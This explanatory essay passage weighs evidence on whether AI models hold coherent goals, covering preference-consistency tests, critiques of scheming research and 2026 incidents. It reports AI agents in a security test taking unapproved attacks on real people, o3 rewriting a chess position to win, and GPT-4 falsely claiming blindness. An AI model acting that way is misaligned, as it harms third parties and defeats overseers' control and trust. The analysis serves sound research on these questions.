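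Ajayi and colleagues devised a harder test of coherence. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A set about an endangered animal, for instance, might run from near extinction to full recovery. They had models choose between every version and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a partial recovery to some other outcome, it should also prefer a full recovery to that outcome. A set passed its comparison with an unrelated outcome only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

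Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of comparisons passed on average. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, scored 80.1%, while a base model scored 10.1%. The models could identify the better version, and picked it 97.3% of the time when shown two side by side. Larger models did not reliably score higher, for example among the three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
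| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning did not help every model, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with it.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps from the worst version to the best independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, about 61% of comparisons would pass (0.92⁶), which is close to Ajayi and colleagues' average. Preferences also mostly rose in the right order on their less strict measures. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and most consistent about protecting life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data.

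Unstable answers do not show that a language model has no goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* mentions the objection that a model lacks the desires an agent needs if it answers differently from one prompt to the next. The same argument would imply that people have no goals, because their preferences also shift with wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

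The instability is better evidence against the narrower claim that surveys reveal a model's fixed values. Surveys also rely on a model's reports about itself, and models have been poor at predicting their own behaviour under pressure. A survey can show a pattern in a model's answers, but researchers still have to test whether that pattern predicts what the model does while working on a task.

### Lessons from ape language

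Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers who study AI "scheming" (the secret pursuit of aims that people would not approve of) are repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978, many researchers believed they were close to a breakthrough.

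The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared these hopes until he recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as questioners had prompted Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and mostly repeated that he wanted an orange. The evidence fitted the more mundane explanation that he made signs more or less at random until somebody gave him what he wanted. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

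Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking stories in research on AI. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many experiments also lack a proper comparison. In some of them, researchers tell a model to reach one goal at all costs, then show it information that points to another, and report alarming behaviour when it wavers. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story. If a model told to recommend one dessert learns that another is better, and sometimes recommends the second, nobody would call this a threat to humanity. Yet the structure of the experiment is the same. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition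 of a hack included any unexpected move, which might simply have been a bad one. (They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.)

Critics also object to using words such as "pretending" and "willing" for a system that can play many parts. A good actor can improvise a convincing gangster, but the performance is little evidence of what the actor wants or will do after the show.

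These criticisms are strong, and they apply to some of the evidence above. Mazeika and colleagues described the values they found in GPT-4o as "deeply ingrained biases" without giving the model a neutral option, and Khan and colleagues tested what happens with one. The criticisms apply less to Everitt and colleagues, because they measured what random choices would achieve and tested each ability separately. The comparison with an actor is weaker for products that play the same assistant all day, because they rarely leave the role.

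This warning about evidence doesn't support the claim that models *cannot* have goals. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming is possible in theory and that current methods don't justify strong conclusions either way. The history of ape language research also shows how narrow a negative result can be. Terrace was right about Nim, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that an AI system, which is also not human, later mastered language.

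### The incidents of 2026

Since that warning, AI agents have caused trouble outside invented scenarios. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a routine security test had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The test gave them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI acknowledged that the design of its test had partly enabled what they did.

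Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal. The psychologist William James noted in 1890 that iron filings will press forever against a card that separates them from a magnet, while Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, will look for a way over it. The agents behaved more like Romeo, because they took several different kinds of steps towards the same end. Assuming that they were trying to complete their task predicts this much better than assuming that they produced plausible text with no direction, so they had a strong predictive goal.

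But the testers supplied the goal, and the incident can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted anything beyond finishing the task or cared about their own survival. In assessing its models' incidents, Anthropic identified a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task" and a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet. An agent that pursues an assigned goal too single-mindedly can harm people as much as one with a hostile goal of its own, but developers would have to correct a different fault in each.

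Another explanation, the role-play account, is that the agents thought the situation was fictional. AISI was at first unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unapproved attack.

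If the agent believed the test was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of what it would do when it knew real people were involved. But the tendency Anthropic found makes this explanation less reassuring, because a model that disregards signs that it is on the real internet can keep treating real people as fictional characters.

How often models behave like this varies, and newer models don't always do it less. In simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unapproved action of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.
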